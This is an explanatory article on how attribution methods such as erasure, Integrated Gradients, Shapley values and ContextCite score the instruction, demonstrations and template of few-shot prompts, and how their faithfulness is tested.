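# Explaining prompt-based language models: how attribution methods handle in-context examples and prompt wording

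## What is there to explain when a model is prompted?

An attribution method gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a number, called an attribution score, for its share in one output. Many papers call this score saliency. If a model labels a film review positive, the word "superb" might get a high score and the word "the" a score near zero. Researchers developed most of these methods on models that do one job, such as sorting reviews, and receive one item at a time. Large language models usually get the job itself as part of the prompt, which is all the text they receive, through an instruction, some worked examples or both. Attribution then has to account for these parts of the prompt as well as the words of the review.

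### How a model gets its task

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a long list of numbers, a vector called the token's embedding. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes embeddings in which words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Embeddings matter for attribution because several methods calculate how the output would respond to a very small change in the input, and such a change can be made to a vector but not to a word.

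The model uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. To write a longer text, it picks one token, appends it and predicts again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Speech and Language Processing* how next-token prediction can also classify text. They give a model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, and take the more probable one as the answer. An attribution method needs a single number to explain, which here can be the probability of "positive" or its lead over "negative".

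Developers can fine-tune a model for a task by training it further on labelled examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. This was the standard method for models of up to about a billion weights, such as Google's BERT. Developers often added a few layers on top that could only output one of the task's classes. The fine-tuned model could then classify a review, for example, without any instructions in its input.

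Prompting can leave a model's weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with an instruction only (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). These worked examples are called demonstrations, and picking up a task from them is called in-context learning. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, only the context and the network's internal activity change during this process.

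In practice the two routes overlap. Most chat models have had extra training to make them follow instructions. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) added the words "It was" and a blank to each sentence and had their models fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". They still adjusted some or all of the weights with that prompt in place. For attribution, the useful distinction is where the task description is when the model answers.

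### The parts of a prompt

Here is a small few-shot prompt for sentiment:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Answer: positive

Review: The battery died after two days.
Answer: negative

Review: I finished the book in one sitting.
Answer: positive

Review: The plot is thin, but the acting is superb.
Answer:
```

The first line is the instruction. Three demonstrations follow, each pairing an input (the review) with its label (the answer). The last review is the query, which the model should answer. "Review:", "Answer:" and the line breaks are template tokens, the fixed formatting repeated around every item. The model makes its prediction at the final "Answer:", which is also part of the template. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly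 the same division, but also splits the demonstration inputs into content words and stopwords (punctuation and small connecting words).

Prompts in real products hold more than this. A developer usually puts a system prompt in front, which sets the model's role and which the user does not see. Chat systems add template tokens of their own to mark whose turn it is. Once the model has started to write, its own earlier tokens, the generated prefix, also feed into each new prediction. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports how one set of scores fell across these parts, on prompts built from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions:

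| Part of the input | Average share of total attribution |
|---|---|
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |

Three quarters of the total attribution fell outside the question. Much of the template's share went to the beginning-of-sequence token, which draws attention inside the network but carries no content, so a user learns very little from a large score there.

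Prompt length adds to the difficulty. Leading models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) raises the question of whether all the tokens in a long prompt are needed and whether they all help.

### When the task is in the input

A fine-tuned sentiment classifier applies the same task to every review, so an explanation of its output can cover only the words of the review. In the sample prompt, "superb" leads to the answer "positive" only because another part of the prompt sets up a choice between "positive" and "negative". That part might be the instruction, which names both labels, or the demonstrations. A capable model could probably do the task with either one alone, so it is far from obvious how to divide the credit between them.

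The role of demonstrations is easier to see when the labels are meaningless. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave language models of three to four billion weights lists of sentences, with pleasant ones labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". The models could not have learned this code in training, so they had to work it out from the prompt. Gao and Gao then replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and changed nothing else. On a set of six-demonstration prompts that covered sentiment and other two-way distinctions, the correct label's lead in log-probability shrank by an average of 2.87 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means the ratio between the two labels' probabilities fell by a factor of about 18. When the replacement was a different sentence of the same class and length, the lead changed by only 0.08 nats. An explanation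 confined to the query would miss the whole effect, since the query stayed the same throughout.

Gao and Gao also traced how demonstrations affect the answer. About twenty attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another, copy the class of each demonstration's sentence into the label token after it. At the query, about ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy out the labels that match. A demonstration's sentence thus affects the answer through its label, so one could argue for crediting either the sentence or the label.

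Sometimes an explanation should attribute a model's answer mostly to one demonstration. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives a puzzle in which "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Another demonstration turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", which rules out doubling, so the query "i" should give "iii". This deciding demonstration, which the paper calls the "aha example", has no letter in common with the query, but an explanation that left it out would omit the reason for the answer. Ye and colleagues argue more generally that attribution scores for a few-shot prompt have to reflect how the model learned from the examples as well as how it got from the query to its answer.

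Early comparisons did not score the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues, who knew of no previous work on attribution scores from prompted models, put eight demonstrations into each prompt for Vicuna, an open chat model, and scored only the words of the query. This kept the scores comparable with those from other models but left the demonstrations unscored.

### Three questions to keep apart

The question carried over from using attribution methods on fine-tuned classifiers is which words of the query mattered. In the sample prompt, the question is whether "superb" outweighed "thin", and by how much.

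The natural unit for judging which demonstrations mattered is the whole demonstration. Most methods score tokens, so researchers have to choose how to score a whole demonstration, for instance by adding up its token scores or by removing it from the prompt. It is also uncertain what a demonstration contributes. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that its main benefit is to show the task and the output format, since demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results. In a sentiment task, a demonstration may therefore matter a great deal without teaching the model which reviews are positive.

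One question is which wording in the instruction or template mattered. People who ask this usually want to know whether the model would have given the same answer with different wording, such as "Classify the sentiment" in the first line or "Label:" instead of "Answer:". The alternative wording is not in the prompt, so scores for the existing tokens address the question only indirectly.

The answers to these three questions may differ, even though a single heat map, which colours each token by its score, can seem to show all of them. For example, a demonstration can be decisive even when no single word in it scores high, and a template token can score high even when any other separator would have worked as well.

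### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a method identifies "superb" as the main reason for the answer "positive" in the sample prompt. Most people would find that explanation convincing, but the model's output may not have depended on the word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

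A hypothetical model could simply repeat the last label in its prompt. It would output "positive" because the third demonstration ends in "positive", even if the review being classified called the acting dreadful. An explanation that points to "superb" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would put the score on the label of a different review, which a reader might well mistake for a bug. This example is exaggerated, but the tendency exists. Gao and Gao found a group of attention heads that work against the most recent label, and disabling them biased the model towards that label.

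Bai and colleagues blocked the query's access to the model's internal representations of different kinds of token in the demonstrations, while always leaving the labels visible. Blocking the content words, which a person would read for meaning, made little difference to accuracy. Blocking template tokens and stopwords reduced it much more. A heat map that highlights the content words may therefore seem plausible to readers but misrepresent what the answer directly drew on. Further experiments indicated that the content words still contribute indirectly, through information that the model gathers into its representations of the template tokens and stopwords.

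An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, though none of the maps reflect how the model works. The problem is more serious in another of their examples, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation of it. They conclude that human approval can measure only plausibility, and that faithfulness must be tested on the model itself. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

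### How surveys have divided the subject

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, split the field into a fine-tuning paradigm and a prompting paradigm, and reviewed attribution methods mainly under fine-tuning. They judged the traditional methods unsuitable for prompted models. They argued that these models rely on reasoning, which makes explanations of single predictions much less meaningful, that the models are too complex for simple stand-in models to imitate, and that computationally demanding methods become infeasible at hundreds of billions of weights.

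The argument from reasoning looks the weakest, because a user who wants to know which paragraph of a prompt led to a wrong answer is asking about a single prediction, whatever reasoning produced it. The strength of the argument from compute depends on the attribution method. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Exact Shapley values average a part's effect over every combination of the other parts, so the number of passes doubles with each added part and exceeds a million for twenty parts.

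Zhao and colleagues also observed that fine-tuned and prompted models can perform very differently on the same task, which suggests that they reach their predictions in different ways. They added that a comprehensive comparison of the models' explanations was still lacking. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted methods by model architecture instead of by whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted, on the grounds that each architecture processes its input differently.

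Sarpong and Commey still class attribution for large language models as an open problem, and they list four difficulties. First, a language model produces a sequence, so researchers must choose which number to explain: the score of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer was correct. Second, they must choose which units receive credit, from fragments of words to entire documents. Third, attribution requires a lot of computation. Fourth, researchers must assign credit to particular demonstrations, which Sarpong and Commey call "a new problem class", with no obvious counterpart among the methods they survey. Their search covered publications up to the end of 2024, with one later exception, and by then Ye and colleagues had already begun to test how well existing methods assign credit to demonstrations.

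## How do attribution methods score the parts of a prompt?

In the formulas below, f is the number to explain, usually the probability of the model's answer ("positive", for the last review in the sample prompt) or the logarithm of that probability. The parts to score can be tokens, sentences or whole demonstrations. The methods differ in how they compute each part's score from f.

### Erasure

The most direct method runs the model on the full prompt, removes one part, runs the model again and records the difference:

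```
erasure_i = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without part i)
```

If the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full prompt and 0.60 with "superb" removed, "superb" scores 0.30. A negative score means the part made the answer less likely. Many papers call this method leave-one-out.

Researchers remove parts of a prompt in different ways. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deleted the text. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, set the token's embedding to zero. Ye and colleagues blocked attention to the token in every layer, which keeps the other tokens in their original positions. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. If one sentence is about John, the next is about Charlie and a third begins with "He", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. Demonstrations seldom refer to one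 another, so deleting one is less likely to cause this problem than deleting a sentence from an article. Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, describe a variant, ReAGent, which swaps each token for plausible alternatives so that the text stays natural.

### Gradients

Token-by-token erasure takes one run of the model per token. Gradients give a rougher answer for all the tokens at once. After computing f, a program can work backwards through the network and find how fast f would change with each number in each token's embedding. If an embedding e has d numbers, its gradient g has d numbers too, and there are two common ways of reducing them to a score:

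```
gradient norm_i    = |g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_d|
input × gradient_i = e_1·g_1 + e_2·g_2 + … + e_d·g_d
```

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the answer is to a token. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the token favoured the answer or counted against it. Input times gradient keeps the sign. It estimates how f would change if the token were erased by setting its embedding to zero, assuming f keeps changing at its current rate along the way.

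That assumption often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real prompt:

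```
IG_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i( b + α(e − b) ) dα
```

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the prompt, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, as in input times gradient. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a series of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the exact integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

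The scores add up to f(prompt) − f(baseline), a property called completeness. If the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the prompt and 0.02 for the baseline, the token scores should add up to 0.88. If their sum is far off, the program needs more points.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance, although no real text has all-zero embeddings. Padding tokens and average embeddings are alternatives, and the choice can change the scores a great deal. In a few-shot prompt, a baseline that blanks out everything also blanks out the task, and Ye and colleagues suspect that this is why Integrated Gradients did so badly at finding their deciding demonstrations. A researcher can also blank out only part of the prompt, as Sundararajan and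 colleagues did in the translation example, where they left the start and end markers in place. If the instruction, the template and the query were left in place too, the scores would divide up only what the demonstrations added.

### Attention weights

At each position in the text, an attention head assigns a weight to every token it can attend to, and these weights add up to 1. The simplest attention-based score requires only one run of the model. It takes the weights at the position where the model predicts its answer, averages them over all heads and layers, and adds up the averages for the tokens in each part of the prompt.

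Attention weights are harder to interpret after the first layer, because each token's position then also holds information about other tokens. In Gao and Gao's circuit, for example, attention to a demonstration's label is indirectly attention to its sentence. A refinement called attention rollout tries to trace these indirect routes by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. It first averages each matrix with the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry each token's vector forward unchanged.

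In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on question answering and summarization, plain averaged attention came close to their own method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is hard to recommend for a model on which it hasn't been tested. Rollout was less effective than the plain average.

### Shapley values

Erasure tests each part against a prompt that contains all the others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, tests it against every possible selection of the others:

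```
Shapley_i = average over all orderings of the parts of
            [ f(parts before i, plus i) − f(parts before i) ]
```

An "ordering" is the order in which the procedure adds parts to the prompt, while each part keeps its usual place in the text. With eight demonstrations there are 256 selections, and the model can run on all of them. With 50 there are about 10¹⁵, so researchers sample. They draw a random ordering, start from a prompt with no demonstrations, add them one by one and record how much f changes at each step. They repeat this with new orderings and average the changes for each demonstration. The changes in any one ordering add up to the difference in f between the full prompt and the prompt with no demonstrations, so Shapley values satisfy completeness even when they are estimated from a small sample.

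Sundararajan and colleagues worried that many of these partial inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data, which could distort the scores. This concern is serious for tokens, since a review with a random half of its words missing is gibberish. It is much weaker for demonstrations, because a prompt with three demonstrations instead of eight is still an ordinary prompt.

### Linear models fitted to random ablations

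Another approach is to remove random sets of parts and fit a simple formula to the results. For each run, a mask z records which parts stayed in (1) and which were out (0). The formula, called a surrogate, predicts f from the mask:

```
f ≈ w_0 + w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_n·z_n
```

The weight w_i is then the attribution score of part i. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced this idea as LIME, which explains any classifier by approximating it near one input. LIME uses a heuristic rule that makes masks count for more in the fit when they leave the input nearly intact.

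*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that one particular rule makes the fitted weights equal to the Shapley values. For a mask that keeps k of n parts, the rule is

```
importance = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. With 50 demonstrations, a mask that keeps just one has an importance of 0.02, and a mask that keeps 25 has less than 10⁻¹⁵. For the full and the empty prompt the formula divides by zero, which amounts to requiring an exact fit at both. This version is known as Kernel SHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats it as one member of a family of methods that fit a simple function to a complicated one and differ in their perturbations and their measure of error.

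ContextCite adapts the approach to text that a language model has written. It splits the context into sentences and creates each mask by flipping a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether it stays. It then runs the model on what is left and records the probability p of the original response. A linear formula can give values below 0 or above 1, which probabilities cannot take, so ContextCite converts each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no limits. Counting all masks equally, it fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

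The penalty reduces the number of runs the method needs. Usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, meaning that removing one of them changes the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across their three main benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat erasure, attention and gradient norm at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. Weighting all masks equally also worked better than using Kernel SHAP's weights in the same regression, especially with few runs.

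Bau Lab advises caution with all such methods, citing 2024 research which found that transformers cannot represent purely additive functions. ContextCite's results partly address this concern, since a sum can predict the effect of removing sentences from a particular prompt well even if the model is not additive in general. But the fit was worse when Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

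### Two prompts on which the methods disagree

Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations and either is enough to show the model the task. Let x₁ and x₂ say how far each is present, from 0 to 1, and let

```
f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)
```

With both demonstrations present, x₁ + x₂ is 2 and f is 1. A small change to either input leaves f at 1, so the gradient is zero for both demonstrations, as is input times gradient. Erasure also gives both a score of 0, because removing the first leaves f = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the same holds for the second.

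Integrated Gradients starts from (0, 0) and raises both values together. The gradient for each demonstration is 1 over the first half of the path, where f rises, and 0 over the second half, where f is flat, so it averages 0.5. The Shapley calculation considers both orders in which the demonstrations can be added. In each order, the first demonstration raises f from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each demonstration goes first once, so each gets 0.5.

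In the second prompt, the model chooses between two answers. Its probability of being right is 1 if it has demonstration C and at least one of A and B. Otherwise it guesses, and the probability is 0.5. This resembles Ye and colleagues' puzzles, where the deciding demonstration settles the rule only in comparison with another one. Removing C from the full prompt lowers the probability to 0.5, so erasure gives C a score of 0.5. Removing A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get 0.

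For the Shapley values, there are six orderings to go through:

| Order of adding | Demonstration that raises f from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets 4/6 of the gain of 0.5, which is 1/3. A and B each get 1/6 of it, which is 1/12. A linear formula fitted to all eight masks, weighted equally and with no penalty, instead gives 3/8 to C and 1/8 each to A and B.

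All of these numbers are correct. Erasure measures the effect of removing one demonstration from this prompt while leaving everything else unchanged, and Shapley values divide the total gain among the demonstrations. A developer who uses one as if it were the other can draw wrong conclusions. In the first prompt, someone who deleted both demonstrations because their erasure scores were zero would lower f from 1 to 0. In the second, someone who relied on A's Shapley value would expect removing A to lower f by 1/12, but f would stay the same.

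Few-shot prompts are full of redundancy of the first sort, since all the demonstrations illustrate the same task. The more interchangeable demonstrations there are, the more the methods' scores disagree. If there are five and any one is enough, erasure gives each 0 and Shapley gives each 1/5. A linear fit to coin-flip masks gives each 1/16, because a demonstration makes a difference only when the other four are all removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear formula breaks down in this situation, when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few ablated prompts to test the formula's predictions.

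Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions, though both satisfy completeness. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while the Shapley method gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

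Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements of this kind to five choices a method can build in: what it means for a part to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow from one to the other, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores. The disagreement is large in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

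### From tokens to a demonstration

Ye and colleagues scored each demonstration by adding up the scores of all the tokens in its input and answer. For erasure, they instead removed the whole demonstration at once. Influence functions, which come from research on training data, also treat each demonstration as a unit.

The sum of a demonstration's token scores can be quite different from the effect of removing the whole demonstration. The sample prompt's first demonstration calls a film "warm" and "funny" and its ending "perfect". Deleting any one of these words may change nothing, because the others still show that the review is positive. The token scores would then add up to about zero even if the demonstration as a whole mattered a lot. The sum can also be too large. If two tokens are useless without each other and together add 0.3 to f, erasing either one lowers f by 0.3, so their scores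 add up to 0.6, twice the effect of removing the pair.

Shapley values have a similar problem. Suppose f is 1 if the prompt contains two particular tokens from one demonstration and one from another, and 0 otherwise. Each of the three tokens gets 1/3, so the first demonstration's total is 2/3. Scoring whole demonstrations instead of tokens gives each demonstration 1/2. Scoring tokens therefore gives more credit to the demonstration with more necessary tokens, although the output depends equally on both demonstrations.

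A demonstration's length can also affect its score when token scores are summed. Gradient norms are never negative, so a long demonstration can get a high total from many unimportant tokens. With signed scores, large positive and negative values can cancel out. Ye and colleagues tried either taking the highest token score in each demonstration or averaging the token embeddings into one vector before computing the score. Both alternatives gave much the same overall pattern as summing. However, their demonstrations were very short, so this is weak evidence about prompts in which one demonstration is a sentence and another is a page.

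### Why this answer instead of that one

A high score for the token "Answer:" may mean only that the token tells the model to give a label. It does not explain why the label is "positive". Contrastive attribution narrows the question by naming an alternative answer, the foil, and explaining the model's preference for the answer it gave, the target:

```
contrastive erasure_i = erasure_i for the target − erasure_i for the foil
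contrastive gradient  = gradient of [ f(target) − f(foil) ]
```

The contrastive gradient then replaces the ordinary gradient in the gradient norm or input times gradient. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and linear surrogates keep their usual formulas, with f set to the difference between the two outputs. Attention weights have no contrastive form because they are the same whichever answer the researcher asks about.

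In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". A contrastive explanation, which compares "barking" with an alternative word called the foil, highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

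They also tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, where a rule identifies the word that should determine the prediction. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched these words better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores was greater when the deciding word was further from the prediction, which is encouraging for long prompts. Because the test measures agreement with grammar, it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

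For prompts, contrastive scores can depend heavily on whether they are computed from probabilities, log-probabilities or logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 and "negative" 0.10, and removing "Answer:" halves both because the model no longer expects to give a label. The token doesn't affect the choice between the two labels, but in probabilities its contrastive erasure score is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, barely lower than the ordinary score of 0.45. In log-probabilities, both labels fall by the same amount, so the contrastive score is 0. Logits, which Yin and Neubig's definition allows, also give 0. Ye and colleagues defined their contrastive scores on probabilities. Their foil was the answer that the wrong rule would give, such as "ii" instead of "iii" in the puzzle about adding or doubling letters.

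### Access and cost

The table gives the cost of explaining one answer to a prompt with 50 demonstrations of 40 tokens each, or 2,000 tokens in all.

| Method | What the user needs | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internal attention weights | 1 |
| Gradient norm, input × gradient | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20–300 forward and backward |
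| Erasure of each token | Output probabilities | 2,001 |
| Erasure of each demonstration | Output probabilities | 51 |
| Shapley by demonstration, exact | Output probabilities | about 10¹⁵ |
| Shapley by demonstration, 100 sampled orderings | Output probabilities | about 5,000 |
| ContextCite | Output probabilities | 32–256 |

Scoring larger units saves more computation than any refinement of the method. Erasing demonstrations instead of tokens cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 40, and the model can process the ablated prompts in parallel. ContextCite can also reuse its runs to explain several statements in the same response. Gradient methods need few runs, but the user must be able to load the model's weights, and the backward pass takes a lot of computing power. Ye and colleagues cite this as a reason for leaving out models as large as Llama-2-70B.

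Some services return text without probabilities. A user can estimate them by running each prompt repeatedly and counting how often the answer appears, but with 100 runs per prompt the standard error can still be as high as 0.05, and the total rises from 51 runs to 5,100.

Several recent methods avoid most of these runs by substituting another model for the one they explain. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes exact Shapley values practical to compute in this way. It stores every token of the context with an encoding of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it encodes the question and the response so far, looks up the most similar stored encodings and predicts the next token by a vote among the tokens attached to them. A stored token's Shapley value depends on how often its presence swings the vote towards the token the model actually wrote. For this kind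 of vote, exact values can be calculated in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens, instead of doubling with each added token.

Xiao and colleagues report gains of 11 to 23% in attribution accuracy over earlier methods on two benchmarks. Their method defines contribution more narrowly, since a stored token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the response. This suits names, dates and figures copied from a document. In the sample prompt, however, only the "positive" labels could get credit for the answer "positive", even if the word "superb" also influenced it.

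Other methods learn the scores by training. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each component inside a model an adjustable score. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, overwrites the rest with values from a different input, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The resulting ranking should hold for any k. The method scores a model's internal components over a whole set of examples, so it does not yet explain a single prompt. Arora and colleagues also proved that a single training step yields, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients, so the older method's scores are a kind of first estimate of the learned ones.

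Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, address services that return only text. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a network to distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones. They then use this network to train a smaller one, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that fit a given part of the response. Training penalizes the interpreter for selecting too many sentences or omitting any that fit well. Once trained, the interpreter explains a response in one pass, without calling the target model.

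The interpreter explains a response without removing anything from the target model's prompt, so it could pick out a sentence that matches the response but had no effect on it. Rezaee and colleagues train it against mismatched fragments of prompts and responses to discourage shortcuts such as matching by topic. They describe their method as observational, not causal. A developer who wants to know what the target model would have written without a particular sentence still has to delete that sentence and run the model again.

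## How can we tell whether the scores are faithful?

Most faithfulness tests use erasure. If a method gives "superb" the highest score, removing that word should lower the probability of "positive" more than removing any other. It is hard to decide what should replace the removed text and how large a change should count as a pass.

### Deleting, keeping and revealing

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two tests that became standard. Both begin by selecting the top-scored tokens. One deletes them, and the other deletes everything else:

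```
comprehensiveness = f(full input) − f(input without the top-scored tokens)
sufficiency       = f(full input) − f(top-scored tokens alone)
```

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depended on the selected tokens. Sufficiency has a misleading name, since a low score is better and means the selected tokens nearly reproduce the output by themselves. Both scores depend on how many tokens the test selects, so DeYoung and colleagues repeated each test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

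Deletion and insertion tests go through the ranking one token at a time. Suppose a method ranks three words of the sample prompt's last review in the order "superb", "acting", "plot". The deletion test removes them in that order. The insertion test starts with all three missing and puts them back in the same order. With invented probabilities for "positive", the results might be:

| Step | Deletion | Insertion |
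|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "superb" | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| "acting" | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "plot" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.79 |

A good ranking gives a low average for deletion and a high one for insertion. The opposite ranking would swap the two averages.

In few-shot prompts with interchangeable demonstrations, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can contradict each other. A method that selects only one of two such demonstrations scores zero on both tests, which is perfect for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness.

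Erasure has an advantage in deletion tests because its scores come from the same operation. For the first token deleted, no ranking can beat one made by erasing each token in turn and measuring the same output.

Raw results also need a baseline, because some models lose confidence whichever tokens are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also ran the tests with random scores, averaged over 10 runs. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, while LIME had 0.212. On film reviews, attention weights were more plausible than LIME, since they better matched the evidence that people had marked, but they were less faithful by this test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against LIME's 0.187.

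Those models were small classifiers trained for each task. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* applies deletion and insertion to a model that generates its answers. Integrated Gradients rankings beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

### Text unlike the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues' worry about partial inputs also applies to these tests. Researchers had long suspected that the tests confuse the effect of losing information with the effect of the remaining text being strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument too weak. They pointed out that, for a particular trained model, removing the tokens is unambiguously what changed the output.

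Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on text unlike that data, the output also depends on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights. They imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word. The fine-tuning data contained no masks, so the model never learned what sentiment to assign to one. Each word's score is then the difference between the model's output for that word and its essentially arbitrary output for the mask.

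A test's perturbation operator is the method it uses to remove text. Hase and colleagues compared five, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on two datasets. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the operator. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. Deleting the tokens outright was usually worse. On film-review sentences, setting their embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than masking did. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

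Hase and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the test. They added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed, so that the model became familiar with incomplete text. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and almost erased the differences between operators. The explanations then often did worse on the tests. For one search method, comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make the tests easier to pass, because more can be gained by searching for tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. A good test result may therefore be partly due to the model's poor handling of unfamiliar inputs.

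Another of their results weakens the case for using sufficiency to measure explanation quality. They allowed each method about 1,000 runs per explanation. A random search, which tried different sets of tokens and kept the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. The search had an advantage because it optimized sufficiency directly. But its success also shows that a model can give the same answer from a set of tokens alone even if it did not rely on those tokens in the full text.

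### When the removed text sets the task

Removing tokens from a prompt can also make the task unclear. If a deletion test can remove any part of the sample prompt, it may remove the final "Answer:", and the model may then continue the review instead of labelling it. If the test removes the instruction and the demonstrations' labels, the prompt no longer shows that the options are "positive" and "negative". In both cases the probability of "positive" falls, however favourable the review is. A sufficiency test can disrupt the prompt even more, because the top-scored tokens alone might read "funny positive died negative superb", which doesn't describe a task.

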